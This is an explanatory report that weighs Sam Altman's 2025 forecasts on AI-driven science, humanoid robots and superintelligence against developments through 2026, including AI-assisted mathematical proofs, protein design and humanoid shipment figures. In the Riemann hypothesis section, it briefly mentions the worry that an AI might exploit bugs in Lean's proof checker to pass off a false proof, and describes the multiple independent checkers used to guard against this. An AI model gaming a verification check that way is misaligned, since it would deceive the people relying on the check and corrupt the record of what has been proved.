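# Sam Altman's June 2025 forecasts on the Uncapped podcast: AI science, humanoid robots and superintelligence

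## What Altman said in June 2025, and which dates he gave

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. On 17 June 2025 his brother Jack Altman, a venture capital investor, published a 37-minute interview with him as Episode 13 of the podcast *Uncapped with Jack Altman*. Early in the conversation, Sam Altman made three forecasts about artificial intelligence. He said that AI would discover new science, and that good humanoid robots, which are roughly human in shape and can work in places built for people, were within reach. He also said that superintelligence, a term he used loosely for AI that exceeds the best humans at most intellectual work, might arrive and change society less than people expect.

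The years often attached to these forecasts, 2026 for the science and 2027 for the robots, come from *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay Altman posted on his blog on 10 June 2025, a week before the episode came out. Press accounts of the interview contain neither year. Journalists reported a horizon of five to ten years from the interview itself, which means between mid-2030 and mid-2035. Whether anyone can say in December 2026 that Altman was right or wrong depends a good deal on which dates they use.

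The exact wording of Altman's forecasts is hard to establish because most press stories led with his remark that Meta had tried to hire away his staff with $100 million signing bonuses, and gave the forecasts only a few lines at the end.

### AI in the middle of 2025

That spring, Altman kept coming back to o3, a model OpenAI had released in April. It is a reasoning model, which means a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Developers usually train such a model by giving it many problems whose answers a computer can check, letting it write out long attempts, and reinforcing whatever led to correct answers. Mathematics and programming suit this method best, and reasoning models improved fastest there, which partly explains why Altman's evidence for scientific ability relies so heavily on contests in those two subjects.

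In May he had spoken at AI Ascent, a conference that the venture capital firm Sequoia hosts for founders and investors. In Sequoia's transcript, *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’*, his interviewer put ChatGPT's audience at more than 500 million people a week and asked whether GPT-5, then unreleased, would be smarter than everyone in the room. Altman replied that o3 was "already pretty smart". In June he told Garry Tan, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, that o3 had cost five times as much a week earlier. In the same conversation, which The Singju Post transcribed, he said that the models were far ahead of the products people had built on them, so there would be plenty left to build even if the models stopped improving.

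Scientists were mostly using these models as assistants, for tasks such as writing code and searching the literature. Altman wrote in the essay that he was already hearing from scientists who were two or three times more productive than before AI. He named none of them and gave no measure of their output, so the figure is a secondhand report of how they rate themselves. Even if it is accurate, it falls short of his forecast of autonomous science, in which the AI chooses and carries out the steps itself. A scientist who works three times faster with a chatbot still picks the question and judges the answer.

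### New science

The science forecast begins 48 seconds into the episode, and The Independent's *Mark Zuckerberg tried to poach ChatGPT staff for $100m, OpenAI boss says* quotes it most fully. Altman said the most impactful thing "in that five-to-10 year timeframe" would be that "AI will actually discover new science", and added, "This is a crazy claim to make but I think it is true". He thought that if it was correct, it would over time "dwarf everything else".

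The word "that" before the time frame refers to a period already under discussion, so Altman was probably answering a question about the next five to ten years and picking the development he thought would matter most in them. This makes the forecast more a claim about importance than about when AI will start making discoveries. It would still be correct if AI made its first discovery in 2026 and its most valuable ones in 2033. But if AI discovered a fair amount of new science by 2035 and something else it did mattered more, the forecast would be wrong.

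Altman supported his forecasts by saying that OpenAI had "cracked" reasoning in its models and by citing a scientist who claimed to be "three times as productive using o3". He looked ahead to autonomous science and hoped for models that could work out novel physics. Stan Ventures' *Sam Altman Predicts the Future of AI*, a write-up by a marketing agency, adds that he conceded nobody could yet ask ChatGPT for new physics and expect to get it. It also describes astrophysics as promising, because telescopes collect more data than scientists can analyse.

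Each step of this argument has less support than the one before. By June 2025 it was clear enough that o3 could reason well about well-posed problems. It is plausible that it sped up some scientists, though Altman offered only one person's word as evidence. Making discoveries requires something more, because a research question, unlike a contest problem, has no known solution and may not have one at all. Altman had watched the models improve very quickly and had reason to expect them to close this gap, but in his quoted remarks he doesn't explain why that should take five to ten years rather than two or twenty.

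Reports also differ on how much Altman claimed for the models. Fore (2025), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI can rival someone with a PhD*, an article for Fortune, quotes him as saying that AIs can handle "problems that I'd expect an expert PhD in my field to do". Two days later, Arab Times' *OpenAI CEO* (2025) quoted him as saying that they can solve "problems that I'd expect only expert PhDs in my field to tackle". The word "only" strengthens the claim by implying that nobody except an expert could solve these problems. Fore's headline goes beyond the quotation in a different way, by comparing AI with a person who has a PhD. Someone with a doctorate has also had to find a problem worth working on, which Altman doesn't mention in the quoted sentence.

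Stan Ventures distorted the discovery forecast itself more seriously. Its version of the quotation replaces Altman's two hedges, "crazy claim" and "if it is correct", with an ellipsis, so it goes straight from new science to dwarfing everything else.

### Humanoid robots

The brothers turned to humanoid robots at 5:40. Laptop Mag's *Why OpenAI engineers are turning down $100 million from Meta* reports that humanoid robots are one of Altman's dreams and that he thinks they will be achievable within the next 5 to 10 years. Stan Ventures gives the same range for a bigger claim, that functional, reliable humanoids will be part of people's daily surroundings, making deliveries, cleaning and working in warehouses. Both outlets paraphrase Altman, so his exact words remain unconfirmed. Neither mentions an earlier year.

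The difference between the two paraphrases affects how Altman's forecast should be scored later. A single machine doing useful work in a factory trial could show that humanoids are achievable, but having them in daily surroundings would require mass production, a tolerable price, customers, and some assurance that they won't fall on people. Laptop Mag's version is the safer one to judge Altman by, because its quotation of the Meta remark matches The Independent's nearly word for word. This suggests that its writer worked closely from the recording, while Stan Ventures visibly condensed what it quoted.

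According to Stan Ventures, Altman also said that robot bodies lagged behind the AI that would run them. He had some relevant experience, since OpenAI had once worked on a robot hand and had trouble with the mechanics. If he was right, better language models alone would do little to bring humanoids closer, and the robot forecast depended on engineering that OpenAI did not control.

### Superintelligence

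From 8:27, Altman talked about superintelligence. He expected extremely capable models but said he was "totally confused" about the society that would follow. Stan Ventures reports that he raised the possibility that somebody builds a machine with an IQ of 400 and everyone goes on working and living the same way. He did expect employment to change. Fore quotes him as saying "A lot of jobs will go away", and he thought many others would be transformed. But he said people had always found new ways to be useful to each other and new status games to play, and he was "not a believer that that ever runs out". His example was podcasting, an industry that had grown enormously in a decade. He thought the jobs of the future would sound "sillier and sillier" to people today.

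Altman had made the same point at more length in the essay. He wrote that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence" and that the process so far was less weird than it seemed it should be. He explained that people get used to things. They marvel that a machine can write a beautiful paragraph, and soon wonder when it will write a beautiful novel. He also wrote that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think most of us have fake jobs, and that the jobs of a thousand years from now may look equally fake to us but feel important to the people doing them.

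Altman gave no year for superintelligence in these forecasts, and he used the term loosely. In the essay he also called ChatGPT, "in some big sense", already more powerful than any human who has ever lived. He seems to have meant its reach, since he went on to mention the hundreds of millions of people who rely on it, but a system can reach that many people without out-thinking the best physicist. His forecast about society is nearly unfalsifiable as written, because he said the 2030s "may not be wildly different" in the most important ways but are "likely going to be wildly different" in other ways that are still very important.

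### The forecasts with years on them

The dates come from a short paragraph in the essay. Altman wrote that 2025 "has seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work". Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with many steps instead of only answering questions. He wrote that 2026 "will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights", and that 2027 "may" bring robots "that can do tasks in the real world".

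He had given this sequence the month before at AI Ascent, when an audience member asked where most of the value in AI would come from over the next twelve months. In the Sequoia transcript, Altman answers with a forecast for three calendar years. He said 2025 would be the year of agents doing work, with coding the dominant category. In 2026 he expected "AIs discovering new stuff", and maybe some very large scientific discoveries, which AIs would either make or "assist humans" in making. He thought this was important because he believed that most lasting economic growth comes from better scientific knowledge and from putting it to use. In 2027, he guessed, progress would move into the physical world and robots would go "from a curiosity to a serious economic creator of value". He called all this an "off the top of my head kind of guess".

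This earlier version is looser than the essay about science and stricter about robots. If AIs only have to assist, a mathematician finding a proof with ChatGPT's help is enough to make it true, whereas the essay requires the systems to figure out the insight themselves. The essay's robot forecast requires only machines that do tasks in the real world. Robots were welding cars decades before 2025 and had been vacuuming living rooms for years, so that forecast is either trivially true or about a more general kind of robot that Altman didn't describe. The earlier version's test, serious economic value, could be given a number, although Altman didn't give one.

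Neither dated forecast is about humanoids. The essay mentions them in an undated passage, where Altman imagined people building the first million humanoid robots the old-fashioned way and those robots then running the whole supply chain that makes more of them. The claim that he predicted humanoids by 2027 therefore combines the year in one sentence with a robot mentioned elsewhere.

| Forecast | Where | Date given | How strongly he put it |
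|---|---|---|---|
| AI discovers new science, the most impactful development of the period | *Uncapped*, 17 June 2025, in The Independent | Five to ten years | "I think it is true", but a "crazy claim" |
| Humanoid robots become achievable | *Uncapped*, in Laptop Mag | Five to ten years | Unknown (paraphrase only) |
| Superintelligence arrives and daily life stays much the same | *Uncapped*, in Stan Ventures | None | A possibility |
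| Systems that figure out novel insights | Essay by Altman, 10 June 2025 | 2026 | "will likely" |
| Robots that do real-world tasks | Essay by Altman | 2027 | "may" |
| AIs discover new things, or help humans to | AI Ascent, May 2025, in Sequoia | 2026 | "I would expect"; "maybe" for very large discoveries |
| Robots create serious economic value | AI Ascent, in Sequoia | 2027 | "I would guess" |

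### How the years moved to the podcast

People attribute the essay's dates, 2026 and 2027, to the podcast partly because the two came out a week apart and Altman moved from science to robots in both. Years are also what people remember and repeat. Reporters often combined his statements from different occasions, too. Fore, for instance, took a remark Altman had made earlier in June about AI doing the work of entry-level employees, followed it with the podcast's remark about PhDs, and presented the pair as an escalation. Combining the essay and the podcast in the same way would place the essay's dates in the interview.

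Stan Ventures' write-up may show a small trace of this. It quotes Altman as saying on the podcast that scientists are two to three times more productive, which is nearly the essay's phrase, whereas the scientist he cited in the episode was three times as productive. He could have said both, so I think this is only weak evidence.

People also tend to drop Altman's hedges when they repeat his forecasts. Earlier in the AI Ascent session, he had said that OpenAI had no master plan, that it took its research steps one or two at a time, and that he had never seen people who work backwards from a grand strategy succeed in a big way. So it would be odd to read the three-year outline he gave at the end of the session as a schedule. Yet Sequoia's blurb for the recording advertises "surprisingly specific predictions for the next 2-3 years".

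### What "likely" and "may" commit him to

The essay and the podcast are consistent with each other. Someone could expect the first AI systems with novel insights in 2026, some useful robots in 2027, and humanoids and the really important discoveries in the first half of the 2030s. If no system produces a novel insight by the end of 2026, the essay's forecast would be wrong whatever happens later, but science looking much the same at that point would not be evidence against the claim about 2030 to 2035.

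"Likely" means more than an even chance. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's published scale for such words reserves it for a probability of at least 66%. Altman wasn't using a formal scale, but on that reading he left up to a one-in-three chance that 2026 would pass without the systems he described. If none arrived that year, that would count against his forecast but not refute it. He forecast only the arrival of systems that can do this, so one such system would be enough, whether or not many scientists were using it.

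By writing that robots "may" arrive in 2027, Altman committed himself to almost nothing. Even if they don't arrive, the sentence was true when he wrote it as long as there was a real chance that they would. For the same reason, he deserves only modest credit if they do. His sentence about 2025 is not a forecast, because by June he was describing something he thought had already happened. The version he gave in May, with most of the year still to go, is closer to a forecast.

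Altman was selling the technology he was making forecasts about. When his interviewer at AI Ascent brought up a $40 billion funding round at a valuation of $340 billion, he replied that he thought the company had already announced it. His commercial interest is a reason to discount his enthusiasm, but it doesn't show whether he was wrong, or in which direction. He had also seen more of OpenAI's unreleased work than almost any outside forecaster.

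That leaves the sentence about 2026 as the only forecast in the essay whose deadline falls this month. Its weakness is that Altman did not define "novel insights". The phrase could mean anything from a small fact that nobody had written down before to a discovery on the scale of a new physical law.

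## Did AI discover new science? The record from June 2025 to December 2026

When the essay came out, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the forecast bold in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, but added that this depended on what "novel insights" meant, which the essay had not defined. TechCrunch's report on the essay cited two researchers with deeper doubts. Thomas Wolf, the chief science officer of the AI company Hugging Face, had argued that AI systems cannot ask great questions, so a model that only answered other people's questions would not satisfy him, however hard they were. Kenneth Stanley, a former research lead at OpenAI, had said that the models of the time could not come up with novel hypotheses.

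Altman's various statements could mean any of these, in rising order of difficulty:

- People find a new and correct result with the help of AI, and a person directs the work.
- An AI finds such a result largely on its own, once somebody has given it the problem.
- AI makes discoveries that matter widely outside mathematics and computing.

Results that AI produces under human direction would satisfy his looser forecast of May 2025, but the essay's wording suggests an AI working alone. The podcast's claim that new science will dwarf everything else could hardly come true without discoveries well beyond mathematics.

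Google DeepMind had arguably met the easiest of these standards before Altman made his forecast. In May 2025 it announced AlphaEvolve, a system that improves a pool of computer programs in rounds. In each round, a language model proposes changes, an automatic scorer measures how well each changed program does, and the best go back into the pool. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than in the method mathematicians had been using since 1969. Google DeepMind also tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics and reported improving on the best known solution in about a fifth of them. Researchers chose those problems and wrote the scorers.

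### Glimmers in late 2025

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, wrongly claimed in a post that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, another mathematician, had missed. Bloom runs a website that lists hundreds of Erdős's problems as open or solved, and "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. He called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it.

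Finding those papers was useful, since an old result can sit unnoticed in a journal for decades, but it was not a discovery. The episode also exposed a problem with every later claim of this kind, which is that a computer can check that a proof is correct but can't certify that nobody has proved the same thing before.

Altman himself was more careful that month. On 17 October he told the economist Tyler Cowen that GPT-5 was the first model in which one could see "a glimmer of AI doing new science". In the Conversations with Tyler transcript, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he describes the examples as "very tiny things", such as a new idea or some help with a paper. He thought there was a chance that GPT-6 would "really do it". When Cowen asked what the head of a laboratory should do with such a model, Altman suggested typing in the questions the lab was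 stuck on. He had strong commercial reasons to say GPT-5 was already making discoveries, so his modesty is decent evidence that he didn't think the forecast had come true by then.

OpenAI launched a team called OpenAI for Science in the same month. By then, according to an extract in Genetic Literacy Project's *Can AI revolutionize science research?* (2026), mathematicians, physicists and biologists were reporting that GPT-5 had helped them make a discovery or pointed them towards a solution they might have missed. In November the company and outside scientists collected such cases in a paper, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*. The paper included four new results in mathematics, which the human authors had verified, and described the contributions as modest in scope. Experts chose the problems, steered the model and threw out its mistakes.

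### A formula for gluons

Altman had said he hoped for novel physics, and OpenAI announced some in February 2026. The result concerns scattering amplitudes, which physicists use to compute the probability that particles interact in a particular way. The particles here are gluons, which carry the strong nuclear force. Each gluon has one of two spin orientations, labeled plus and minus. According to textbook arguments, when one gluon is minus and the rest are plus, the amplitude should be zero "at tree level", that is, in the simplest calculations, which leave out quantum loops.

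The textbook argument that the amplitude is zero relies on counting. Each of the *n* gluons contributes a polarisation vector, and every term in the amplitude pairs each vector with either another vector or the particles' momenta. For ordinary momenta, a physicist can choose the vectors so that every pairing between two of them gives zero. Each vector must then pair with a momentum, but the diagrams supply at most *n* − 2 momenta for *n* vectors, so every term vanishes. In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) pointed out that this argument fails when the momenta line up in a special way, which they call half-collinear, because that choice of vectors then involves dividing by zero. In this case, the amplitude turns out not to vanish.

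The physicists worked out the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons, where the expression had 32 terms. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro then greatly simplified the expressions, spotted a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. The formula holds in one special region of the half-collinear momenta, where the core of the amplitude is always 1, −1 or 0. An internal version of the model then reasoned for about 12 hours, arrived at the same formula and proved it. The authors checked the formula by hand against a standard method that builds large amplitudes out of smaller ones, and also checked that it behaves correctly as the energy of one gluon goes to zero.

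So people found the problem and computed the first cases, and AI contributed the general formula and its proof. Weil, who had posted the Erdős claim four months earlier, co-wrote the paper, but this time the claim of novelty has held up. Nathaniel Craig, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, called it "journal-level research". Nima Arkani-Hamed of the Institute for Advanced Study, who had been curious about these processes for about fifteen years, found the formulas strikingly simple and said the example seemed especially well suited to AI tools. OpenAI chose which comments to publish in its announcement, so the opinion of its competitor Anthropic carries more weight. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) called the result genuinely new and asked how far the method would generalise.

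In March, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) generalised the result a little by extending it to gravitons, the particles thought to carry gravity. By August, the original result had become a known exception in the field's literature. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) shows again that these amplitudes generically vanish, and cites the half-collinear case as the one where they don't.

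Colliders are unlikely to measure any of this directly. The alignment works in Klein space, a mathematical setting with two dimensions of time, or with momenta that are complex numbers. Physicists study such settings because simple formulas there have often led them to deeper structure in the theory, but Guevara and colleagues wrote that the role of their amplitudes "remains to be understood". In August, Physics World's *AI model helps physics Nobel laureate out of a decade-old mathematical jam* (Dumé, 2026) reported a second case in physics that was also mathematical. Newpost's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στη φυσική* (2026) stressed that only experiments can settle whether a theory describes nature.

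### Mathematics from May to November 2026

Mathematics moved much faster. On 20 May OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which says that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among *n* points in a plane grows only slightly faster than *n*. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes this as the first time a language model resolved a somewhat famous problem.

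It is also the best-attested case of an AI finding something largely on its own. The Fields Medalist Tim Gowers wrote that the model had used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but that nobody had credited the solution itself to a human and nobody should. His remarks appear in *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's column on mathematics and AI. All mathematicians build on earlier work, so the model's use of it doesn't make the result any less its own.

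In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down even when the flow starts out smooth. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each. Two human mathematicians were nearly as far along, or arguably just as far. Computational Complexity (2026) noted that hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted about his own progress with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. They were following a program that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had begun. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's.

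OpenAI then released hundreds of results on 6 October. Williams counts 706 significant ones, while Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, gives 377, but they may be counting different things. Torres also cites Quanta's reporting that most of the results came from a single prompt, which matters more than the total for judging autonomy. If so, people chose the problem and the model did the rest. OpenAI signs these papers as a company and names no individuals, but readers can learn little from the byline, since a spokesperson explained that everyone at OpenAI had contributed.

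Later that month, OpenAI's models proved that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*). The hypothesis is, roughly, that no algorithm can solve a basic type of logic puzzle much faster than by trying exponentially many possibilities. Computer scientists had used it for years to argue that many other problems were hard, and those arguments now rest on a false premise.

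### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from an easily located family, lie on one vertical line in the complex plane. The zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. If the hypothesis is true, the standard estimate for the number of primes below *x* is never off by much more than the square root of *x*.

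Mathematicians had long known how to prove a simpler relative of the hypothesis, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One proof, due to Stepanov, builds a function that vanishes many times over at every point being counted. A function of limited degree has only so many zeros, so if each point uses up a lot of them, there can't be many points. But vanishing many times over involves derivatives, and whole numbers have no obvious derivatives. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a statement in which Alpöge says that he and Anthropic's model Claude got around this with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each link in the chain imitates one extra order of vanishing.

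Alpöge says he planned to combine two ideas that already worked together in a toy problem, and guided the work to the real setting that resembled it. He says Claude then came up with tens of steps that astonished him. One was that the chain should have √*X* links for a weighted count of the primes up to *X*. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He works for the company that makes Claude, and there is no independent record of who thought of what. Still, Quanta also judged that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the AI. Alpöge's timeline of the advances that led to the proof begins with a result that OpenAI, a rival of his employer, announced on 6 October.

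The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), this appeals to mathematicians because they otherwise check and recheck proofs by hand, and one tiny error can invalidate a finished proof. Volunteers certified this proof within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, lists the checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same output. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly the statement in the library. Several proof checkers, some written by third parties in different programming languages, then accepted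 the proof.

They used so many because AI models had become good at finding bugs in Lean's own checking software, and some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug to pass off a false proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, calls this worry theoretical, because he has not seen an AI agent try it unless somebody asked it to. But he had just built a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept false proofs, and the volunteers ran it on Alpöge's code. The proof is correct and, as far as anyone knows, new. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working on a different proof without AI, but by his own account his 940-page manuscript was far from ready.

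Nobody has yet learned from the proof why the theorem is true. Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and one expert told Quanta that his short summary "reads like it was written by an insane person". The proof still seems to qualify as an "insight", the word Altman used, because it gives mathematicians a correct answer to a question that was open for 167 years and material from which to work out why that answer is true. On a stricter reading of the word, which seems too strict, the gluon formula would be a better example because it fits on a line or two.

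Hardly anyone had expected the proof so soon. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050, and that expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that anybody would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. Altman's "will likely" was cautious compared with those estimates.

### Proteins

Biology offers weaker evidence, some of which is rediscovery. In one impressive case, Google's Co-Scientist took two days to propose a mechanism that a team at Imperial College London had already spent years establishing, according to R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*.

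OpenAI went further on 24 November 2026 with *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. The aim was to design small proteins that stick to a chosen target, as many drugs do. GPT-6.2, a general-purpose model, received the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins. For one of them, it first proposed ways two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes that would fit. Specialised biology models supplied the amino-acid sequences for GPT-6.2's shapes and helped choose which candidates to test.

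In the laboratory tests, which OpenAI ran with a protein company called Onava, 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) bound their targets, including at least one for every target. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares this with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model. The two rates come from separate experiments, so the comparison is only rough. In a second round, the models rewrote parts of existing antibodies, which is easier because the starting protein already binds. In that round, 128 of 182 redesigned sequences for six small antibodies (70%) and 179 of 272 fragments based on five therapeutic antibodies (66%) bound their targets.

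A physical experiment confirmed that some of these new proteins bind to their targets, whereas no experiment has confirmed the formula in Klein space. But RFdiffusion was designing new binding proteins years earlier, so OpenAI's contribution was to show that a general-purpose language model can do much of the same work. Binding is also only an early step towards a medicine, because a protein that binds to its target in a test tube may still be toxic, unstable or ineffective in a patient.

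One would expect this contrast with mathematics, because models learn best where a computer can check the answer. In most sciences a result can look right and be wrong, experiments are slow and expensive, and somebody has to judge whether the question was worth asking. Williams thinks the kind of intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis may not carry over far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding, though nobody knows yet.

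### The three tests applied

AI has helped people find new results under human direction. AlphaEvolve did so before the essay, GPT-5 did so in 2025, and the gluon formula and the Riemann proof removed any doubt.

AI has also found new results largely on its own, though so far mainly in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The unit distance result alone would satisfy the essay's prediction for 2026, which only required such systems to arrive, and it came with seven months of the year left. Fully autonomous science, in which the AI also decides what to work on, has not arrived. Wolf's objection still stands because people are asking the great questions, such as the ones Riemann posed in 1859 and Erdős posed in 1946.

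AI has not yet made a discovery that matters widely outside mathematics and computing. The gluon formula matters to a small part of theoretical physics, and the protein designs have not yet been used to treat anyone. Altman gave this forecast five to ten years, and only a year and a half has passed. A drug candidate that AI designed in 2026 would ordinarily need most of the remaining time for clinical trials alone.

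## How far humanoid robots have come since the forecast

Robotics developers, like medical researchers, have to test their work in the physical world, where every attempt takes time and mistakes cause damage. OpenAI found this out early. In the transcript from Sequoia Capital, Altman lists a robot hand among the company's first bets, from before it had language models. The hand, part of a project called Dactyl, solved a Rubik's Cube in 2019. OpenAI trained the hand's neural network in simulation, varying conditions such as the cube's size and the fingers' friction so that the network would learn to adapt to new conditions, including those of a real hand. An ordinary algorithm worked out which faces to turn, and the network only had to move the fingers. Even so, the hand solved the hardest scrambles about one time in five, according to OpenAI's figures.

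OpenAI then decided to close its robotics team in October 2020. Outsiders learned of this the following July, so accounts give both 2020 and 2021. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots*, OpenAI reasoned that it could reach general AI faster without robots. Humanoid.guide's *OpenAI confirms it will build its own humanoid robot*, which summarises reporting by Forbes, adds that a shortage of data contributed. Altman recalled poor simulators and tendons that kept breaking when he appeared on Bill Gates's podcast in early 2024, an interview in which Fortune (2024) saw a renewed interest in robotics. He had therefore already given up on one robot partly because of its body when he told his brother that robot bodies lagged behind the AI.

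### Hands, motors, batteries and data

Hands are still the worst part of humanoid robots. Tesla has been developing a humanoid called Optimus for about five years, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, agreed on an earnings call in October 2026 that the hand was the main hardware problem. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports Musk's explanation that fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects but also survive constant wear, and that they can't heal as human skin does.

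Each joint also needs an actuator, a unit that combines a motor with gears and sensors. Humanoid.guide cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that actuators make up 40 to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts. Few suppliers make the precision gears and screws, and Chinese plants process most of the rare-earth magnets. Batteries are also a problem. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, advertises about two hours of battery life for its popular G1, so a full shift of work requires spare batteries or spare robots.

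Training data for robots is also scarce. Language models could learn from text that people had already put on the internet, but nobody had recorded on that scale how hard a hand grips a cup or what happens when the cup slips. Companies have to make this data themselves, often by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task from a distance and a model learns to imitate the recorded movements. Mossalgue notes in *Altman says OpenAI will build humanoids, opening a path beyond software* that the American company Figure reported using about 500 hours of teleoperated behaviour to train Helix, the AI for its humanoid.

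In May 2025 Altman said on Bloomberg's *The Circuit with Emily Chang*, "I don't think the world has really had the humanoid robots moment yet", but added that he didn't think it was very far away (quoted in Kanchwala, 2025, *Humanoid Robots Are Coming And They Will Take Over Jobs*). He was warning that people were unprepared for what such robots would do to jobs. *Sam Altman*, The AI Corner's newsletter summary of an interview about a year later, reports that he expected robotics to have its own ChatGPT moment, when ordinary people could try it for themselves, in two to three years, which would mean 2028 or 2029.

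### What would settle the two forecasts

Ordinary industrial robots already met the essay's forecast for 2027 as Altman worded it. Plenty of working robots were not humanoid, although TechRadar concluded at the time that robots doing real tasks would need to be, because the world is built for people. Two weeks after the podcast came out, Amazon announced that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot.

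A stricter and fairer test would be whether, by the end of 2027, customers are paying for robots that can switch between different jobs with little human control, in places not rebuilt for them. Mossalgue suggests judging OpenAI's future robots similarly, by the tasks they finish, how many times people have to step in, and how much they produce between stoppages.

The forecast for 2030 to 2035 requires a human shape, and reliability matters most in judging it. It would clearly come true if an ordinary business or household could buy a humanoid, give it an unfamiliar chore, leave the room, and still be using the same machine a year later. A prototype that completed such a chore unattended once would satisfy only the weaker version, that humanoids become achievable.

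### Who is buying humanoids

Manufacturers now ship tens of thousands of humanoids, though analysts disagree about how many. For 2025, the research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 (Robotics and Automation News, 2026), while the market researcher IDC's figure was about 18,000 (CGTN, *IDC report*, 2026). For the first half of 2026, Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports nearly 25,000, and Counterpoint Research (2026) counted just over 22,000. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two more estimates, from the firm Smart Analytics Global and a Chinese industry alliance.

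| Who counted | Period | Humanoids shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Omdia | 2025 | about 13,000 |
| IDC | 2025 | about 18,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | First half of 2026 | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | First half of 2026 | over 22,000 |
| IDC | First half of 2026 | nearly 25,000 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | First half of 2026 | over 30,000, from Chinese vendors alone |

By any of these counts, more robots shipped in six months of 2026 than in all of 2025. Chinese companies dominate the market. Counterpoint Research credits Shanghai-based AgiBot with 9,700 robots in the half-year and Unitree with more than 7,000, together about three-quarters of the world total. IDC puts China's share at 78%, well below the figure in TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). The figures may differ because one counts robots by destination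 and the other by manufacturer.

Many of these machines are small. Only 1,300 of the 5,200 humanoids that IDC credited to AgiBot for 2025 were full-size. IDC's estimate of $440 million in industry revenue for that year works out to about $24,000 per robot.

Counterpoint Research's breakdown of shipments by use matters more for Altman's forecasts than the totals do. Over 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, research or the production of training data. About 19% went into service and guidance, such as work in shops, 13% into manufacturing and 5% into warehousing. Factories and warehouses therefore received about 4,000 robots, some of them on trial. TechNode reports a rival estimate that over 70% of shipments were industrial and commercial. The two estimates may conflict less than they seem to, because a robot rented out to dance at an event is also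 commercial.

Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) puts Unitree's net profit for the first nine months of the year at 387 million yuan, more than $50 million. Its customers mostly buy its robots to study or watch, so the robots don't have to be able to do a worker's job.

### Optimus and the factory trials

In January 2025, Elon Musk forecast that Tesla would build 10,000 Optimus robots that year. Tesla missed the target, and in January 2026 Musk admitted that none of its robots was doing truly useful factory work, according to *Optimus量产延期，进厂干活的时间表又要推迟了？* (尝鲜派, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the delays.

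The Information reported that Tesla's Optimus output rose from a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*. Tesla keeps most of the robots for testing, training and data collection. Those in its factories work in supervised areas on specific tasks that engineers have programmed. In October Tesla announced the first units good enough to count as production models, but 易 (2026) notes in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* that it disclosed no output, orders or sales revenue.

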